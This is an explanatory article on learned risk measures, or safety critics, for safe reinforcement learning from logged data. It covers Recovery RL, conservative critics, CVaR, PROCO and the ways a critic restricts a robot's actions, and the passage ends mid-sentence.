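# Learned risk measures for safe reinforcement learning from offline data

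## Why learn about risk before the agent acts?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, and some of the trials do damage. Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit that damage. Some of its methods use a learned risk measure, a function that estimates how likely a later accident is if the agent takes a proposed action in the current situation. Engineers can fit this function to recorded experience before the agent acts, then use it to block or replace dangerous actions while the agent learns.

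*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. At each time step, the agent observes a state, such as a camera image and the angles of the arm's joints, and picks an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, which the agent doesn't know at first. In this example, they include how the arm responds to its motors and how a carton slides or topples when pushed. After each step, the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 once the carton is out of the fridge and 0 until then. The policy maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to increase the return, the total reward over an attempt.

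Reinforcement learning suits problems where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*). Its appeal is that nobody has to write down how, for example, a robot should grip a milk carton. But the robot can only find out how by trying actions whose results it does not yet know, and some of those tip the carton over. It then learns nothing until someone wipes up the milk and puts the carton back.

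### Rewards, costs and a yes-or-no label

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the dynamics, the reward function $r$, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. The return of a policy $\pi$ is

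$$R^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with an upper limit. In the general form, a cost can be any number. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station without using more energy than its battery holds. They also warn that "safe" has at least four meanings in this literature: consistent performance, respect for constraints, a reward that matches what people want, and openness to human intervention. Learned risk measures are meant to help an agent respect constraints.

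Work on these measures mostly uses a narrow version of the model, with a single cost function $C(s)$ that equals 1 if a state is unsafe and 0 if it is not. Entry into a state with label 1 is a constraint violation, and it ends the episode. The aim is then to solve

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\{\, R^{\pi} : Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}} \,\},$$

where $Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}$ is the risk measure, the discounted probability of a later violation after a given action in a given state, and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ is the risk threshold, a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. Thananjeyan and colleagues state the constraint for the first state and action of an episode. Their algorithm, though, applies the same threshold at every step.

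The main reason to use a yes-or-no label is that people can supply one. A graded cost would require someone to decide how much worse it is to be four centimetres from a carton than six. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a method for training robots directly on hardware, takes its labels in simulation from the simulator's record of toppled objects and collisions. On the real robot, it takes them from force limits, keep-out regions or notes of failure.

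However, the label alone comes too late to be useful. A robot moving fast towards a wall violates no safety constraint until it hits the wall, and by then no action helps. The risk measure also assigns risk to the earlier states that lead to the collision, including those where the robot can still brake.

The formulation has two limits, however well the risk is learned. First, it constrains a probability, so it gives only statistical safety guarantees, which *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes is true of constrained Markov decision processes in general. Without discounting, a threshold of 0.1 allows an accident in one episode out of ten. Second, discounting loosens the constraint. At a risk discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ of 0.9, a collision certain to happen in ten steps counts as a risk of only about 0.35. The threshold is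 therefore a setting to tune and should not be read as a promised accident rate.

### Each lesson costs an accident

An agent needs many examples of unsafe behaviour to estimate risk well, but it has to act unsafely to produce them itself. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *MESA*, the central method in this subject.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out that if the only safety signal is a binary failure indicator, an agent that trains purely online must fail a few times. A robot learning to push cartons, for example, has no data to distinguish a push that topples a carton from one that nudges it aside until it has toppled one. Even one failure can end training, as in the paper's example of a four-legged robot that learns to run as fast as it can, falls, and is too badly damaged to try again.

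The examples can instead come from settings where accidents do little harm or have already happened. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) lists several: training with a human present, a robot that moves slowly, a simulator, and existing records of incidents such as car accidents. Luo and colleagues consider accident logs from robots that companies or laboratories have already deployed. Thananjeyan and colleagues add that a human supervisor can stage a few violations, or that the robot's mishaps during other tasks can be used. These records need not show the task going well, because a risk measure needs failed attempts, even though they would be poor examples to imitate.

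There is evidence from physical robots that such data help. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a Franka robot arm on three tasks, including pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall. They counted failures that only a person could put right, such as a broken object or one knocked out of reach. Before any online learning, they trained a failure predictor on demonstrations of success and failure, and a second policy on demonstrations of how to escape from near-failures. They kept both fixed while the robot learned online. These failures fell by 73.1% during online learning, and task performance rose by 11.3% on average. The performance gain may not carry over to every task, because their theoretical argument for it assumes that safe actions also serve the task better than risky ones. That is plausible when the job is to push something breakable, but much less so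 when the robot is rewarded for speed.

Learning from earlier data does not eliminate accidents, because any crash in the log still had to happen. A simulator avoids real crashes, but its dynamics may differ from the real machine's. Data from careful operators also contain few accidents to learn from. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) address datasets with almost no violations. They observe that existing methods tend to treat all the data in such a dataset as equally safe, and so miss states that satisfy the constraints now but lead inevitably to a violation within a few steps. To address this, their method uses a learned model of the dynamics and a cost function that a language model helps to build from written descriptions of unsafe states.

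### Three settings that are easy to mix up

All of this work starts from offline data, meaning recorded transitions that each include a state, an action, the next state and a violation label. What happens afterwards differs between settings, and results from one setting do not carry over to another without further argument.

In safe online learning with help from offline data, the agent first fits a risk measure to that data, then uses it to limit risky actions while learning its task by trial and error. *Recovery RL*, *Failure-Aware RL* and *SEVI* work this way. Because the agent keeps gathering data, it can correct a poor risk estimate, but it may violate a safety constraint in the process.

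In fully offline learning, the algorithm must extract a finished policy from recorded data, without trial and error. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) lists three demands it must balance: good task performance, respect for the safety constraints, and closeness to the behaviour in the data. The last demand has no counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) explains why it is needed. The learning procedure estimates the value of actions that rarely occur in the data, where its estimates can be badly wrong, and each update passes the errors on to the estimates for earlier states. An online agent would eventually take such an action and see the result, but an offline agent cannot.

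In the transfer setting, the target environment, where the agent will act, differs from the source environments that supplied the data. Luo and colleagues note that a robot's environment can change in this way when its battery loses voltage or an actuator wears out. In their version of the problem, the unsafe states, such as having fallen, stay the same, but the behaviour that leads to them may be quite different. They object that earlier methods need offline data from the target environment, where collecting enough violations may be too costly or dangerous. Transfer can also be combined with the other settings. MESA learns a risk measure from several source environments, adjusts it with a small dataset from the target, and then uses it during ordinary online learning there.

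### Two meanings of "risk measure"

In finance, and in a good deal of reinforcement learning too, a risk measure is something else: a single number that summarises the bad side of a distribution of outcomes. The best known is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Write $Z(\tau)$ for the return at quantile $\tau$, so that $Z(0.1)$ is the return that only the worst tenth of episodes fall below. Then

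$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha} Z(\tau)\, d\tau,$$

which is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues illustrate the use of conditional value at risk (CVaR) with a simulated car that receives a higher return for arriving sooner but sometimes incurs a large penalty at high speed. An agent that maximised the average return drove as fast as it could and reached the goal in 24 steps. Its return averaged 79.8 over all episodes but only 15.6 over the worst tenth. The agent that maximised CVaR kept its speed below the risky range and took 33 steps, and its return averaged 48.0 both overall and over the worst tenth. Its overall average was therefore about 40% lower, but its average over the worst tenth was about three times as high.

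In the safety literature, risk is the probability of entering a state that somebody has marked as unsafe. It doesn't depend on the return, so it would be the same if the car's reward were ten times as large. This separation of risk from return goes back to Geibel and Wysotzki's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), first published in 2005. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and it seems wrong to them to treat an explosion that may kill people as a deduction from that yield.

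They also have a technical reason, which is that a measure of spread can miss danger completely. In their tests, a policy that headed for the unsafe states as fast as possible had no higher variance of return than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible, because an agent that fails every time gets consistent returns. CVaR would detect such a policy only if the reward included a penalty for the accident, which brings back the problem of deciding how large that penalty should be.

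### From error states to safety critics

Geibel and Wysotzki gave the safety sense of risk its mathematical form. They mark a set $\Phi$ of error states, end the episode when the agent enters one, and define the risk of a state $x$ under a policy $\pi$ as

$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{P}\big(\exists i:\; x_i \in \Phi \,\big|\, x_0 = x\big).$$

If an episode incurs a cost of 1 when it runs into an error state and 0 otherwise, its expected cost equals the probability above. Risk is thus an expected sum of future signals, just as the return is, so the algorithms that learn to predict return from experience can also learn to predict risk. Every later safety critic, the neural network that computes the risk measure, uses this formulation.

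Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose risk stays below a threshold $\omega$. It maximises the weighted difference $\xi V^{\pi} - \rho^{\pi}$, where $V^{\pi}$ is the expected return and $\rho^{\pi}$ is the risk. It starts at $\xi = 0$, which yields the least risky policy, and raises $\xi$ until the risk of some state passes $\omega$. They tested it with a threshold of 0.13 on a grid of 36 cells, 11 of them error states along two edges, where moves went wrong 21% of the time. The least risky policy had a mean value of 0.442. The policy that ignored risk reached 0.46 but pushed two more cells over the threshold. The algorithm chose a policy between the two that kept both cells below the threshold. This lowered the value by at most 4%, though a result on a small grid is little evidence about robots. A second test, on a tank that feeds a distillation column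 and has random inflows, showed that the method could also handle continuous states.

They had considered simply giving accidents a large negative reward, but objected that this leaves the probability of an accident unknown and gives the user no threshold to set. Deep neural networks added a worse problem. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied deep Q-networks, which estimate returns with a neural network trained on a store of past experience. As the policy improves, it stops meeting catastrophes, and the store holds fewer and fewer examples of them. The network's estimates for those states then drift until the policy returns to them. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to keep avoiding them. A penalty does not prevent the problem,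 because the examples that carry it are no longer in the store.

Lipton and colleagues trained a "fear model" to predict whether a state leads to catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. Half of its training examples come from a permanent store of danger states, and the agent's learning target is reduced in proportion to the predicted risk. On the Atari game Asteroids, where they counted each lost life as a catastrophe, the agent scored higher and died less often with the fear model. They also proved that the penalty lowers the return only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. However, the fear model learned from the agent's own catastrophes, so it could prevent later ones but not the first.

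The safety critics of 2020 changed that by moving much of the learning to an earlier phase. Srinivasan and colleagues let the agent fail in a practice environment, trained a critic there, and used it to rule out risky actions on a new task. They noted that earlier methods, including Geibel's, had not tried to transfer learned safety to a different task or environment. Thananjeyan and colleagues adopted the critic, trained it first on offline examples of violations, and gave control to a separate recovery policy whenever the task policy proposed too risky an action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately trained their critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that its errors would tend towards caution. They reported up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures during training than with earlier safe exploration methods.

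## How is a risk measure learned from logged data?

The safety critic has to predict an accident early enough for it to be avoided. Training therefore propagates the violation label back, one recorded step at a time, to the states and actions that led up to the accident.

### A recursion over single transitions

Let $c_t$ be the violation label of the state at step $t$. The risk measure for a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of the labels from now on:

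$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{\infty}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t'-t}\,c_{t'}\;\Big|\;s_t,a_t\Big].$$

A log consists of single transitions, so the formula has to work on one transition at a time. Take the first term out of the sum. If the current state is unsafe, the episode ends there and the sum is 1. If it is safe, the first term is 0, and every remaining term contains at least one factor of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, which can be moved to the front. What remains is the risk measure one step later. Both cases fit into one line:

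$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there.

The factor $(1-c)$ treats a violation as the end of the episode, so each episode counts at most one. An episode with a violation $T$ steps ahead contributes $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{T}$ to the average, and an episode without one contributes 0. Without the factor, a robot that fell and lay on the floor for fifty steps would collect fifty violation labels, and its "risk" could rise far above 1.

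$Q_{\text{risk}}$ is a true probability when $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, as Thananjeyan and colleagues point out. Each episode then counts as 1 if the agent violates the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the chance that the agent ever violates it. A lower value understates the risk of accidents far in the future, but it also limits how much a failure raises the risk assigned to earlier actions, so a fall does not count fully against everything the robot did in the minute before.

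### Fitting the network

Write $\hat{Q}_{\phi}$ for the safety critic, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. For each recorded transition, training compares the network's output with the right-hand side of the recursion and reduces the squared difference:

$$J(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\hat{Q}_{\phi}(s,a) - \big[\,c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\,\hat{Q}_{\text{target}}(s',a')\,\big]\Big)^2.$$

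The expression in square brackets is the training target. It includes an estimate for the next state, so the critic learns partly from its own output. This lets it combine information from different episodes. A transition from an accident-free episode still gets a high risk estimate if it leads to a state from which other episodes ended in accidents. Srinivasan and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary classifier, which could learn the label of a single step but not the accumulated chance of failure over later steps.

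Training the critic on its own output can also be unstable. If the same weights produced both the estimate and the target, every update to the estimate would also move the target. Both papers therefore compute the target with a target network, a copy of the critic whose weights lag behind the critic's.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, two steps from a wall, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$. The log contains one run in which it drove forward twice and hit the wall. The critic first learns a value of 1 for the collision state. The target for the last step forward then becomes $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, and once the critic has learned that, the target for the step before becomes $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The risk values spread back one step at a time, so training has to go over the data repeatedly.

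Papers differ in which state's label they store with each action, and this changes these risk values. Bharadhwaj and colleagues store the label of the state the action led to, while Thananjeyan and colleagues store the label of the state in which it was taken. Under the first convention, the step into the wall has a risk of 1 and the step before it has a risk of 0.8. A risk threshold tuned for one convention is therefore wrong for the other.

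### Risk depends on what the policy does next

The figure of 0.64 assumes that the robot always drives on. Suppose instead that after the first step forward it turns back nine times in ten and then stays out of trouble. The risk of that first step is now

$$0.8 \times (0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0) = 0.064.$$

An action's risk depends on the policy that follows it. The state, the action and the wall are the same in both cases, but the risk is ten times smaller in the second. With a risk threshold of 0.1, the agent may take the step only in the second case.

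A critic trained on logged data needs a source for $a'$. Srinivasan and colleagues' loss takes it from recorded experience, so the critic learns the risk under the policies that produced the recording. They warn that this can make the critic too pessimistic. If the data include a random policy from the start of training, the critic can rate even a cautious action as unsafe because reckless actions followed it. To avoid this, they collect the critic's data with a policy that the critic already restrains.

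Data collected to show accidents come from deliberately reckless behaviour. For their navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent in various parts of the environment and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For a simulated arm that has to lift one block from among others, they guided the gripper to the block and added random noise near it, so that it was likely to topple something. In a log like this, most steps towards an obstacle are followed by further steps towards it. To avoid copying that behaviour, they draw $a'$ in the loss from the agent's current policy, and they continue to update the critic online.

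They recommend offline data with many different kinds of violation, but the amount can be modest. On the block-lifting task they normally used 20,000 transitions, and the method still performed well with 1,000, though not with fewer. On the same task, skipping the offline training of the critic and the recovery policy hurt performance much more than skipping their online updates.

A log without violations causes the opposite failure. Every label is 0, so a critic that outputs 0 for every state and action satisfies the recursion exactly and has zero loss. This critic cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, and more data without violations will not help.

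### Actions that nobody recorded

Drawing $a'$ from the agent's own policy avoids one problem but introduces another that is common to all fully offline learning. The policy may choose an action that never occurs in the log, so no logged data corrects the critic's estimate for it. Suppose the corridor log has no example of hard braking one step from the wall, and the true risk of braking there is 0.8 because the robot would skid into the wall on this floor. If the critic happens to output 0 for this action, a policy that looks for low risk will choose it. The target for the previous step then drops from 0.64 to 0, so the critic learns to underestimate the risk there too.

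Underestimating risk does more damage than overestimating it, because a policy trained to minimise risk will favour dangerous actions whose risk the critic underestimates. If the critic overestimates the risk of a safe action, the agent loses an option. In ordinary reinforcement learning, overestimation causes the equivalent problem, because the policy favours actions whose return the network overestimates.

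*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) illustrates how much a critic depends on which actions it has trained on. Its agent switches from a goal-seeking policy to a pretrained safety policy when it detects danger. With one pretrained safety policy, the agent made no mistakes in three training runs, and with the worst it made more than 25. On a cart-and-pole task, all the mistakes came after the switch, so the agent had detected the danger too late. Just before a typical failure, several critics trained for the same purpose gave very different estimates, which suggests that they had trained on little data from those states and actions.

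### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj and colleagues deal with the asymmetry by pushing the critic's errors towards caution. They start from conservative Q-learning, a method that Kumar and colleagues published in 2020 to keep an offline agent from overestimating the return of unfamiliar actions. It adds a penalty that lowers those estimates. For risk, a high value is bad, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign. Their critic minimises

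$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the stored data and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. The first term raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would take, the second lowers it for actions in the data, and the third is the usual squared error. Where the policy behaves like the data, the first two cancel out.

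The effect is easiest to see if the critic is a simple table with one entry per state and action. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\,|\,s)}{\beta(a\,|\,s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\beta(a|s)$ is the share of the recorded actions in state $s$ that were $a$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an action that the policy takes half the time but that makes up only a tenth of the data gets an extra 0.4 of risk. An action that the policy takes less often than the data do gets slightly less risk than before. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's own choices, but not for every single action.

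The agent uses this critic to screen its actions. It draws up to 100 candidates from its policy, accepts only those below a threshold, and takes the least risky one if none passes. The threshold tightens as the recent failure rate approaches the permitted limit $\chi$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also restrict how far the policy may change in one update, and prove that with high probability the new policy's chance of failure is at most

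$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \zeta + \chi.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the error from estimating the failure rate on a limited sample, $\Delta$ is the amount of overestimation, $\delta$ is the largest permitted policy change, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk, over all states, from following the new policy for one step. More overestimation lowers the upper bound on failures, as intended. But the first term can be very large. For example, it is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$ when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Unless $\epsilon_C$ is tiny or the overestimation is large, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

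The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including a robot arm that pushes an upright block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that walks without falling. The most direct comparison was with a similar safety critic that used an ensemble of networks to estimate its uncertainty instead of deliberately overestimating risk. Both methods eventually brought failures close to zero, but the conservative critic did so much earlier in training. Its task reward was comparable to or better than that of the other methods, including one that ignored safety.

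Stricter limits reduced failures further but slowed learning. Even with the limit set to zero, there were quite a few failures early on, because a barely trained critic is inaccurate whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate. The average fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. In the main experiments, the critic learned from failures during online training, so the results show that overestimation helps a critic that is still receiving new data. They are weaker evidence about a critic trained only on logged data.

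### Estimating a distribution instead of an average

Hospital records are a test case for learning from logged data alone, because an algorithm can't be allowed to experiment on patients. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) uses such records to look for dead-ends, which are states from which a bad outcome can no longer be avoided. It builds on a method by Fatemi and colleagues (2021) that trains two networks without discounting. One predicts a reward of −1 for death, and the other predicts a reward of +1 for survival. Apart from its sign, the first is a risk measure with $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$.

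Killian and colleagues changed the networks to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes, from which they compute the CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$. They also added the penalty from conservative Q-learning. Because death counts as a negative reward here, the penalty makes the estimates more cautious without a change of sign. The system advises against a treatment if both networks' estimates for it fall below set thresholds. It flags the patient's state as a dead-end if both networks' median estimates over all treatments fall below set thresholds.

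They tested it on the intensive-care records of 6,188 patients with sepsis, of whom 836 died. The records gave 42 measurements for each hour, and there were 25 possible treatment combinations. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a system separates patients who died from those who survived, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On patients held back from training, the original method scored 0.663. Adding only the distribution raised this to 0.774, adding only the penalty raised it to 0.769, and adding both raised it to 0.791. Each change alone gave most of the improvement, and the result for the penalty is good evidence that deliberate caution also helps when a critic is trained only on logged data.

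It is less clear why the distribution helps. For a yes-or-no outcome without discounting, a correctly learned distribution contains no more information than the probability. If a patient has a 5% chance of dying, half of the worst tenth of outcomes are deaths, so the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is −0.5. In general, the CVaR is $-\min(1, p/\alpha)$, where $p$ is the probability of death. It ranks patients in the same order as $p$, except that all patients with a risk above $\alpha$ tie. The better score must therefore come from how the networks learn. With a risk discount below 1, the distribution would add information, because it would also reflect how soon the violation comes.

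The new method also gave its warnings about 10 hours earlier on average. Part of that difference comes from raising alarms more readily, since it flagged survivors earlier too. Killian and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that clinicians choose $\alpha$ and the thresholds to suit the setting. Their method handles only a fixed list of actions, such as treatment combinations, so it would need changes to work with a robot's continuous movements. They do not claim that any treatment caused the outcomes that followed it.

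### When the log contains almost no accidents

The sepsis data contained hundreds of deaths to learn from. Xue and colleagues designed their method, PROCO, for logs with almost no such examples.

PROCO first gives a language model an explanation of the numbers in the agent's observation and of the safety constraint. The model then writes a short program that labels a state as safe or unsafe, with instructions to make the program somewhat stricter than the constraint. PROCO checks the program against data. The program should flag all 100 recorded unsafe samples kept for this purpose and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If it does not, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

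In one task, the rule was to stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and not to touch pillars. The first program flagged only 2% of the safe samples. The second extended the hazard distance to 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 metres.

PROCO next generates examples of violations. It trains several models of the dynamics on the log and keeps the best five. Starting from recorded states, it runs the current policy with some added noise, predicts where the agent would end up, and keeps the predicted paths that the program labels unsafe. In the main experiments these paths were a single step long, because prediction errors build up over longer ones. The program therefore has to be strict. For example, a robot moving too fast to stop may be several steps from the wall, so a one-step path can reach an unsafe state only if the program also labels a zone around the wall unsafe.

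From these examples PROCO learns a quantity related to the risk measure but not identical to it. It gives each state a value $h$, positive if the state is unsafe and zero or negative if it is safe, and fits

$$Q_h(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,\max\big\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\big\}.$$

For simulated steps, it uses the worst prediction among the five models. The minimum over $a'$ replaces the average over a policy's next actions, so the formula gives the outcome if the agent does its best from then on. In the corridor, a step towards the wall is acceptable as long as the robot can still turn back, even if the robot in the log never did. In principle, the result therefore doesn't depend on the policy that collected the data, although in practice the minimum is approximated from actions in the log and the simulated steps.

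Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks after deleting all the unsafe data from the training sets. They added it to three existing methods for learning safe policies offline, called FISOR, CAPS and LSPC. In the averages below, a reward of 0 is the lowest return in the dataset and 1 is the highest, and a cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks solved safely |
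|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |

The large gain in safety comes with a large loss in reward. On one task, in which a simulated car has to press the right button, adding PROCO to FISOR cut the cost from 25.96 to 0.99, but the reward fell from 0.57 to 0.00 because the car achieved almost nothing. The result was better for a simulated running robot with a speed limit, whose cost fell from 16.13 to zero while its reward fell from 1.03 to 0.48. Some loss is unavoidable for the robot because it earned its reward by speeding.

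The same tests show that deliberately overestimating cost cannot make up for a lack of violations in the data. CCAC, which also uses pessimistic cost estimates, had an average cost of 12.55, far worse than the 4.44 of a policy that only imitated the data. PROCO's simulated violations also lowered the average cost of three methods that learn an expected cost, as a safety critic does. The largest drop was from 17.58 to 4.33, but none of the three came close to a safe average.

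With FISOR as the base, removing any one part of PROCO raised the average cost from 0.60, to 1.27 without the simulated steps, 1.45 without the checks on the program, and 1.51 without the instruction to be strict. Simulating five steps instead of one raised it to 4.41. Nearly all of that increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to model.

Real violations are still useful when the data contains them. When Xue and colleagues put back a tenth of the unsafe data, FISOR alone still had an average cost of about 7, compared with about 0.75 with PROCO. When they put back all of it, FISOR was safer with PROCO but earned more reward alone. PROCO needs observations from which a program can work out whether the constraint holds, so it cannot yet be used for robots that act on camera images.

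## How does a risk measure restrict what the agent does?

A safety critic only outputs a risk estimate, which engineers can use to restrict the agent in four ways. They can penalise risk while the policy trains, discard risky actions and sample others, hand control to a second policy, or change a risky action just enough to make it safe. All four can use the same critic, but they affect task learning differently and are vulnerable to different errors in the critic.

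In a simplified version of the corridor example, the robot only chooses how fast to drive forward. It earns more reward for going faster, and its task policy proposes 0.8 metres per second. The critic's risk estimate in this state is 0 for speeds up to 0.3 m/s and rises by 0.1 for each further 0.1 m/s, so the proposed speed has an estimated risk of 0.5. With a risk threshold of 0.2, the fastest permissible speed is 0.5 m/s.

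### Penalising risk during training

A penalty leaves the proposed action alone and changes the objective that the policy trains on. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with a standard version, Lagrangian relaxation, which solves

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\; L_{\text{policy}}(s;\pi) + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big] - \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}\Big).$$

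Here $L_{\text{policy}}$ is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the expected return rises, and the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight on risk. Training alternates between changing the policy to lower the whole expression and adjusting $\lambda$. The multiplier rises if the average risk of the policy's actions is above the threshold and falls, though never below zero, if the average is below.

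The robot in the corridor therefore still drives at 0.8 m/s, and the penalty only affects later attempts. Suppose its training loss falls by 2 for each extra metre per second, while the risk rises by 1. As long as $\lambda$ is below 2, each update makes the robot faster. $\lambda$ grows because the risk exceeds the threshold, but the robot may hit the wall several times before $\lambda$ passes 2 and the updates start to slow it down.

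The right penalty weight $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the reward, so it is hard to guess. Thananjeyan and colleagues settled on starting values from 10 to 5,000 across seven tasks. They also warn that seeking reward and avoiding risk can conflict, which can make a single policy worse at the task. The advantage of the penalty is that the policy itself learns to avoid risk, so it should depend less on a filter once training ends.

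Two variants in the comparison use the same critic. Risk-sensitive policy optimisation lowers $\lambda$ to zero on a fixed schedule, which makes the agent cautious early on and lets it pursue reward freely later. Reward-constrained policy optimisation subtracts $\lambda\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$ from the reward at every step, so the agent's estimate of its return also reflects the risk of later actions.

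When the estimated risk is used as a penalty, the critic must have a useful slope as well as a correct value, because the policy update follows how the estimate changes as the action changes. If the critic outputs 0.99 for every speed above 0.7 m/s, the penalty does not push an agent in that range to slow down a little. This can easily happen because the critics in this comparison end in a sigmoid, which keeps the output between 0 and 1 but flattens out near both ends. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) describes the same problem in a robot-arm planner that used a collision classifier as a penalty. The classifier's slope was almost zero far from an obstacle and very steep close to it, and the planner got stuck.

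### Rejecting risky actions

Rejection takes effect before the robot moves. Srinivasan and colleagues replace the policy $\pi$ with a masked version that never picks an action above the threshold:

$$\bar{\pi}(a\,|\,s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a\,|\,s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When actions are continuous, the agent cannot check them all, so it checks a fixed number of candidates, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agent does. Among those that pass, it favours the ones that are more likely under the policy. If none passes, it takes the least risky one.

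In the corridor, the policy might produce candidates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 m/s. Only 0.4 m/s passes, with a risk of 0.1, so the robot drives at that speed even though 0.5 m/s would have been acceptable. If all the candidates lay between 0.7 and 0.9 m/s, the robot would drive at 0.7 m/s, with twice the permitted risk. Rejection can only select from the actions the policy produces, and a policy that has learned to favor high speeds may never produce braking. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn for the rest of the episode.

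The critic only has to place each action on the correct side of the threshold, and to rank the candidates correctly when none passes, so its slope doesn't matter here. However, drawing more candidates isn't automatically safer, because it gives the critic more chances to be wrong. Suppose that every available action is unsafe and the critic mistakenly passes 2% of them. If its errors were independent, at least one of 100 candidates would pass 87% of the time. In practice a critic makes similar errors on similar actions, so this figure is only illustrative.

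Rejection alone also does not directly train the policy to stop proposing risky speeds. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore combine it with a penalty by adding $\nu\,(\varepsilon_{\text{risk}} - Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a))$ to the policy's objective, where $\nu$ is a multiplier that grows while the estimated risk is too high. This penalty gradually shifts the policy's proposals into the permitted range, with the mask blocking dangerous actions immediately.

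### Handing control to a recovery policy

Recovery RL uses two policies. The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety, and the recovery policy minimises the estimated risk and ignores reward. The critic decides which of them acts. It divides all pairs of states and actions into a safe set and a recovery set,

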